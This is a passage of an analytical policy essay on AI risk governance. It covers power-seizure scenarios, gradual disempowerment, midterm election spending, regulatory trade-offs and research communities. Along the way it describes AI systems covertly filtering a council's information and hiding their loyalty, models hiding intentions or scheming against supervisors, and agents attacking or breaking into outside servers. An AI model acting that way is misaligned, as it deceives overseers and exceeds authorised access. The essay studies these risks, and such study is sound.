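Hadshar replies that some of the same developments that could let a misaligned AI seize power could also let the people who control AI do so. In one of her scenarios, a fictional company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, merges all the country's AI development into a secret project under a nine-member council. Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's software. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most proposals and filter what the other members learn, always slightly in the company's favour.

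The other members would see the same thing if the software were favouring itself. Apex's executives might not know either, because an AI that can hide its loyalty from the council could also hide it from them. A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI also removes the people who could have shut that AI down. Someone who accepts all this could still think a takeover by people is more likely, since it requires only AI that obeys.

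### Small harms that add up

Two accounts go further and argue that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, separates two hypotheses:

- In the decisive version, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.
- In the accumulative version, smaller harms build up and weaken society, until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

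Kasirzadeh compares the second hypothesis to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total can do irreversible damage. She uses systems analysis to trace how a disturbance spreads. A fault in one part of a system passes to the parts that depend on it, and grows as they build on it or feed it back to its source. For example, a government might watch its citizens more closely, meet resistance, and respond with still more surveillance, weakening democracy each time. Past some threshold, the whole system changes suddenly.

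Her main scenario is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Each harm leaves civilisation less able to survive the next, so no single one has to end it. If this is right, people who fight manipulation or unemployment are also reducing existential risk, and they have less reason to argue with people who focus on that risk.

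The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is its threshold. Kasirzadeh suggests setting it through expert judgement, precedent and monitoring, but leaves the task to others. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, but there is no common unit for measuring harms as different as lost jobs and fake videos. Without such a unit, almost any harm could count as a step towards catastrophe, and only a collapse would show whether it was one. The 2040 scenario also includes small laboratories using AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Such a pathogen could cause a decisive catastrophe without decades of decline, so this part of the scenario adds little support to the accumulative hypothesis.

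Societies also repair themselves. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the feedback in these scenarios only makes things worse, and that they show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Suppose AI reduced a society's resilience by 3% every year. If people restored 2%, the society would steadily weaken, but if they restored 3%, it could live with the same harms indefinitely. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but her hypothesis requires damage to outpace repair over the long run, and nobody knows how to measure either.

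### Institutions that stop needing people

The second account requires neither a final shock nor an AI that seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
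3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. A company can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and use that influence to get richer.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

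About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, which people mostly fund by working, is about 70% of GDP. A government funded by workers' taxes has a selfish reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, that reason would be much weaker.

This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and people stop training for work they expect AI to take. In the milder version, people stay rich through investments or state benefits while the economy increasingly serves purposes that aren't theirs. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete people for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even as the economy booms.

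*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 paper, treats this as a process with no single defining event. On this view, much of the protection against existential risk has to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs, including through unemployment benefits.

Oil states provide a partial test of the claim about taxes. Political scientists have found that governments with large oil revenues tend to be less democratic, which supports the claim. But Norway was a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and remains one. Norway still needs its workers, though, so its example can't show what would happen in a state that didn't.

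The argument for the extreme version is weaker. AI systems can't take land from people unless the law lets them or their owners buy it, and voters can change the law. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the state and public opinion. Jedlička expects much more resistance. He thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity". People could still lose, however, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

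### Who is entitled to decide on a slowdown

A slowdown would harm people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment, and a company that keeps building dangerous AI also puts people at risk without their agreement. The question of who may decide therefore arises with or without a slowdown.

Companies know their own models best and can act fastest. Each is entitled to stop its own work, but nobody elected its executives to set limits for everyone else, and they can change their minds whenever the limits become expensive.

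A president has a better claim to decide and can act almost as quickly, as the Commerce Department showed in June when it made Anthropic withdraw two models. But the public never saw the standard behind that decision. A president could also be lenient with friendly companies or exempt the armed forces.

Within a country, a legislature has the strongest claim to decide on an AI slowdown, at least one that lasts more than a few weeks. It includes the parties that lost the election, debates in public and can repeal what it has passed. Because it is slow, it would probably have to let an agency order short halts under conditions set beforehand.

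None of these represents people abroad, who would also be harmed by a catastrophe or by delay. An international body could, but its legitimacy would depend on its design. Five countries can each veto UN Security Council decisions, and many UN members are not democracies. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers but would not represent most of the world's people. A treaty that other countries joined after their legislatures ratified it would have a much better claim to legitimacy, but that could take years.

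### AI money in the midterms

A legislature has a weaker claim to decide if the companies it regulates help choose its members. In the American elections of November 2026, AI super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Stan (2026) cites a tracker for this total in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Two rival networks received most of the attention.

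| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Anthropic; Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | Over $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

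Both networks got money from the AI industry, so this was largely a fight within the industry. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections.

Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Sledge puts the two networks' spending at $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's June primary. Stan's figures for that race add up to slightly more. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, another supporter of regulation who had campaigned on AI safety.

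After that, the networks avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The largest such sum was $4.8 million, which Leading the Future's side spent to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

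Win rates are a poor measure of what such money achieves. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the cryptocurrency industry's main network won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, though most of that money came from crypto.

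The losses are weak evidence too. Republicans did badly across the country, so most of those whom either AI network had backed in the closest races lost. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that safety groups "won big", but the Democrats they supported might have won anyway. The industry could also try again with far more money, since the full $79 million is about a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares two weeks later.

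### What the results changed

Democrats won both the House and the Senate, Franzen reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (2026). From January they will control the committees, so they can call AI executives to testify. They plan bills on independent testing, on companies' liability for harm and on the electricity costs of data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In October, House Democrats asked five companies to report cases in which their AI did things its designers hadn't intended.

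President Trump can still veto anything Democrats pass. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought they might have 56 senators and as many as 261 House members. Even then, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 House Republicans to override a veto. Hashim still expects a strong law early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, because Trump may decide that opposing one is a losing position. An analyst quoted by AsiaOne thinks Democrats could also attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

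The election result wasn't a mandate to slow AI development. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local contests. A Reuters poll in October found that most voters wanted new rules and thought the government wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough, but people can want rules without wanting slower development.

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. Local voters worried about their electricity bills may therefore slow AI more than any of the September warnings did. The votes are also evidence against the idea that people will drift into disempowerment without resisting. But Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail only after AI has replaced much human work, which hasn't happened yet.

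### Emergency powers

To stop a dangerous training run, a government would need to know where the chips are, get inspectors into laboratories and act before the courts had ruled. It would probably want secrecy as well. A leader who wanted to control AI for other reasons would ask for the same powers and could use fear of runaway AI as a convincing pretext.

The danger is greatest if the government can take over AI development as well as stop it. A law that halted everyone's training, including the military's, would give officials no new capabilities. A law that halted training only at private companies while a state project continued would create the kind of monopoly Carvalho and Hadshar fear.

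Emergency powers can also be hard to end. In the United States, the president can veto a resolution that ends a national emergency, so Congress may need two thirds of both houses, whereas South Korea's National Assembly needed only a simple majority to overturn martial law. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979, mostly a basis for sanctions, was still in force more than 45 years later.

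Denying the government any such power isn't clearly safer, because in a crisis it would improvise, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic. If Congress wrote the power in advance, it could make each order expire after, say, 90 days unless Congress renewed it, and apply the same limits to the government's own models. Hadshar warns that people in authority may remove such safeguards once they become inconvenient. That would be easier if AI had already replaced the officials and soldiers who might have refused.

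## Rules that serve both concerns and rules that force a choice

Some rules help with runaway AI, jobs, market power and democracy together, while others help with one of these concerns by making another worse. Most of the choices are still open in the United States, because the country had no mandatory national framework for AI companies when Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) came out in September.

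The table compares eight measures. The entries are judgements, because few measures have existed long enough for anyone to observe their effects.

| Measure | Loss of control | Jobs | Competition | Democratic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Reveals near misses, if the definition covers them | Helps only if harm at work counts as an incident | Small burden | Good if the public sees the reports |
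| Outside audits | Tests a company's claims before disaster | Helps if auditors also examine hiring and management software | Costs small firms relatively more | Good if the auditor is independent |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes what tests miss | Exposes unlawful uses, but doesn't save jobs | Almost none | Good |
| Legal liability | Deters harm a company could pay for | Covers unlawful dismissal, not lawful automation | Hard on firms that can't get insurance | Brings evidence into court, but after the harm |
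| Compute thresholds | Cover the largest models, miss dangerous small ones | Almost none | Spare small firms at first | Easy to check |
| Limits on open-weight models | Slow the spread of models nobody can recall | May slow automation by keeping AI expensive | Strengthen the leading closed firms | Leave fewer outsiders able to inspect models |
| Limits on new data centres | Slow some training, or move it elsewhere | Cost building jobs, may delay automation | Favour firms that already have capacity | Give local people a say, mostly about other issues |
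| Enforced delay | Gives time to examine a model | Little effect | Depends on whether rivals must wait too | Depends on who sets the delay and who sees the findings |

### Reporting, audits and whistleblowers

Regulators can learn from incident reports about dangers they didn't know to look for, but how much they learn depends on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that the Act defines a "serious incident" only for AI systems, which are built for some use, and not for the models inside them. A model that attacks an outside company during a test may not yet be part of such a system, so the attack may not meet the definition.

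A legislature could widen the definition of a reportable incident to include, for example, a program that wrongly dismisses hundreds of workers. The office that receives the existing reports could receive these too. It would also need permission to share them with labour inspectors, who might otherwise never see them, because California and New York keep incident reports secret.

Audits can also serve both concerns, if the auditor doesn't just apply the company's own standard. An article in Just Security criticises current rules for still letting each company decide how much cybersecurity risk is acceptable. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* says that auditors need to understand data, organisations and professional training as well as models. A team with that knowledge could examine both an employer's software and a frontier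 laboratory, which a team of machine-learning specialists probably couldn't do.

Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of the eight measures, costing a small firm almost nothing unless it retaliates. California's law on catastrophic risk covers only employees whose job is to assess such risks. Wider protection would also cover a payroll clerk who notices that their employer is using software to fire people illegally.

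### Liability

Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* argues for liability on the grounds that companies take more risks when somebody else pays for the damage. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* is sceptical of liability but concedes that its supporters have a point, because firms will probably let AI make larger and larger decisions.

Liability works best for harms that are unlawful and within the company's means to pay for, such as a break-in or a biased dismissal. It does nothing for a worker whose employer lawfully replaces her, and little about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company. For the second problem, an article in Lawfare proposes "shared residual liability", under which frontier firms would jointly cover damage that the responsible firm couldn't pay for. Each firm would then have a reason to watch the others for recklessness, but also to keep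 newcomers out of the market, since it might have to help pay for their mistakes.

### Thresholds and delays

Compute thresholds suit the fear of runaway AI better than they suit the other concerns. Software that screens job applicants or predicts sepsis needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power set as a threshold in American law. People who care mainly about present harms therefore have good reason to reject a large-model threshold as the boundary of all AI regulation.

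A computation threshold is also an unreliable boundary for dangerous models. Lawfare warns that a fixed size limit soon misses new designs that are dangerous at smaller scales. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in a little over three years by one that takes 10^25, well below the American threshold. Legislators can reduce the problem by letting an agency extend the rules to smaller models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities, though the agency then needs people who can run those tests.

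An enforced delay affects jobs less than one might expect, because a company could presumably still sell its new model to employers during the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. It could affect competition much more. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months on average. A 90-day delay could erase that lead if it applied only to the leaders, but would preserve it if it applied to everyone.

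### Open-weight models

Safety and competition conflict most sharply over open-weight models. If a released model turns out to be misaligned, its developer can't switch off the copies. But anyone can run these models without paying a leading laboratory, which makes them one of the main checks on the laboratories' power.

This became a public fight in July 2026, when American officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, and that David Sacks and other critics saw possible regulatory capture. Two days later, a large group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against "premature restrictions". One signatory was Hugging Face, whose servers OpenAI's agents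 broke into that same month. Anthropic did not sign, and Masnick (2026) notes in *Open weights* that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed they were missing.

The letter admits that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Both arguments are reasonable for cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei, replying for Anthropic, doubts they hold for biology, where an attacker might work fast and a vaccine takes far longer.

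Amodei says the company has never wanted a ban, and that a ban on use by American businesses would protect American AI firms without stopping criminals. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* also opposes a ban, comparing it to tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices. Amodei instead wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

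Masnick replies that Anthropic "just wants to ban everything that makes them good". That is unfair to a proposal that would exempt weaker models entirely, but the same test could still affect open and closed models differently. Suppose one model of each kind could help someone make a biological weapon, and both have filters that block such requests. The closed model could pass a test with its filters on. The open model should be tested with its filters off, because users can remove them, and it would fail. That is the right result if the danger is real, but it still leaves customers with only the closed model.

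*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers may release more of a model as they demonstrate more safety. But nobody has agreed on what developers must demonstrate, and until that is settled, the strictness of the tiers could depend on who writes them.

Labour has a smaller stake in access to open-weight models. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers in December to preserve that access, partly because open-weight models lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Cheaper AI helps small employers, but it also lowers the cost of replacing workers.

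### Data centres

Limits on data centres have moved faster than most AI safety laws, for reasons that have little to do with safety. In June, New York's legislature approved a one-year halt on permits for large new data centres, along with protections for households (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). By mid-July the state had a one-year moratorium, and Long and Webb (2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*) found supporters of AI worried that Democrats elsewhere would copy it. In early December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

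The idea has also reached Congress. Progressive Secretary's campaign page *Tell Congress to pass the "Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act"* asks people to support a bill to pause AI data centres nationwide. In November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium, amid a backlash over energy costs and the environment (Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

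A moratorium on new data centres is a crude protection against runaway AI. It blocks them whether they would train frontier models or store hospital records, and companies can keep training in the ones they already have. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Companies without such a data centre would have to rent from those that have one, so the moratorium would also strengthen the biggest cloud firms.

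Turner Lee and West, in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, want governments to hold the companies accountable instead of imposing moratoriums. The two approaches could work together, since a state that controls permits could grant them only to companies that disclose their electricity use and accept outside audits.

### How to divide 100 inspectors

Even rules that serve both sides need staff to enforce them. Suppose a regulator has 100 inspectors for two jobs, testing frontier models and investigating workers' and consumers' complaints about AI. On either job, four times as many inspectors achieve twice as much, because they take the clearest cases first. The regulator values results from frontier testing twice as highly, so the total benefit is

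B = 2√F + √W

where F is the effective number of inspectors on frontier testing and W the effective number on workplace and consumer cases. Some work helps both teams, such as writing software that records what an AI agent did. If x inspectors test frontier models, and a share s of each team's work is also useful to the other, then

F = x + s(100 − x)

W = (100 − x) + sx

The last column of the table shows how much benefit the regulator loses, compared with the best split, by always assigning 20 inspectors to frontier testing and 80 to complaints.

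| Share of work useful to both (s) | Best split, frontier / complaints | Effective staff, frontier / complaints | Loss from a 20 / 80 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 87 / 13 | 88 / 22 | 16% |
| 25% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 25 | 13% |
| 50% | 100 / 0 | 100 / 50 | 8% |
| 100% | Any | 100 / 100 | None |

The more the teams share, the more the regulator can concentrate its staff on its priority, because the other team still benefits. The zeros shouldn't be taken literally, since shared software can't interview a dismissed worker and a real regulator would keep some people on complaints. A regulator that valued complaints twice as highly would get the same splits with the teams reversed, and one that valued both equally would split its staff 50/50 however much the teams shared.

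Sharing also reduces the loss from choosing the wrong priority, so people who disagree about which danger comes first have a common interest in funding shared tools. But sharing won't settle the argument for someone who thinks frontier testing is ten times as valuable. With nothing shared, the same formula would assign 99 of the 100 inspectors to frontier testing based on that person's valuation.

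Nobody has measured s for a real regulator. It is probably high for legal powers, secure computers and evidence handling, and much lower for the tests, because checking whether a model can copy itself to another server takes different skills from checking whether it rejects older job applicants.

### Two research communities

The people who could do these jobs mostly come from two separate fields. AI safety researchers study loss of control and related dangers, while AI ethics researchers study bias, fairness and accountability. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two groups work together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

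The researchers found that 83.1% of collaborations were between authors of the same type, safety or ethics. Safety and ethics authors were also somewhat less connected to each other than chance would predict. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs with one author of each type, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller's most dramatic finding is weaker than it looks. They take the connection between the two fields to be fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled. A few prolific people link most research networks, whether or not the network has two camps. The paper also counts 51% of the authors in the network as "mixed" because their papers contain terms from both fields. One stray keyword could be enough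 for that label, so the figure may overstate how many people work on both.

Roytburg and Miller want shared tests, joint conferences and combined methods. For example, a test could require a model both to resist attempts to get round its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Safety researchers' techniques for looking inside models could help auditors trace the source of a bias. If these proposals worked, they would raise s.

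Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, call those proposals premature, because the two fields may want incompatible things. They separate three goals that all go by the name "alignment":

- the model reliably does the task its developer intended;
- its use does not create or worsen social harms;
- it does not pursue goals that could lead to an AI takeover.

Progress on one concern can set back another. A model that invents fewer facts spreads less misinformation, but it is also more competent, which makes it more dangerous if it is secretly working against its supervisors. Training a model to keep its written reasoning inoffensive might please users but also teach it to hide its intentions.

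These conflicts are plausible, but Jha and colleagues haven't shown how large they are. They list the link between fewer invented facts and a greater ability to scheme as a question for future research. They also accept that some work serves more than one goal. Filtering training data, for example, may help against both social harms and a takeover, at little cost to how well the model does its tasks. (They describe "Mind the Gap" as a study of citations, although it measured co-authorship.)

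Their most useful point for legislators is that a law requiring audits should name the harm the auditor has to look for. The EU's AI Act mentions "alignment with human intent" without separating the goals this could cover, so an official could order a test for bias when the worry was that a model might copy itself, or the reverse. Both kinds of auditor could still work in one office.

### Whether one ban would ease every concern

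In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a way to avoid most of these trade-offs. He would bar AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above the best human level. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the three or stays under guaranteed human control. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he argues that AI with all three properties would escape control and worsen unemployment, the concentration of power, surveillance, the decline of democracy and the risk of war. Barring it should therefore help with all of these problems at once.

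Another chapter of Keep the Future Human, *How to not build AGI*, sets out the rules. Governments would count the computation that goes into each model and cap it at 10^27 operations. They would also cap the computation used to run a model at 10^20 operations a second. The most capable models would need licences. Developers of AI with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they weren't careless. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence.

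The proposal helps most against loss of control, though Aguirre calls computation a "blunt" proxy for danger and expects the caps to need tightening as methods improve. The line was also easier to draw in March 2025, when AI systems had little autonomy. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked on their own for days. If those agents are already close to the line, enforcing it could mean withdrawing products that businesses use.

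In the next chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre expects fewer jobs to disappear completely but says that "huge labor displacement is still probable". If the Stanford payroll study is right, young workers began to lose out while employers were using AI well short of what Aguirre would ban. His rules would also have allowed the manipulative chatbots that shifted voters' opinions and the police surveillance platform in Xinjiang. Aguirre accepts that such harms need laws of their own, and suggests a basic income and limits on AI that impersonates people.

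A cap on the largest models stops the leader from pulling further ahead, while competitors can still catch up to the cap. That makes it better for competition than limits on open weights, though Aguirre wants those too for powerful models. He doubts that open models do much to spread power, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives.

So the ban would probably prevent the worst version of each harm but leave much of the present harm in place. Preventing the worst is a substantial benefit if AI of this kind is close, but the ban wouldn't replace labour law, competition law or protection for voters.

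Giving officials the power to shut down AI models would also create a new danger for democracy. Aguirre suggests chips that need regular permission to keep running, so that officials could stop a model by withholding the next approval. He would let them see how much computation a company used, but not its data. They could still shut down the models of a company that had broken no rule, or one whose customers included the government's opponents. Before anyone installed such chips, a legislature would have to decide who may order a shutdown and give the company a quick way to challenge the order in court.
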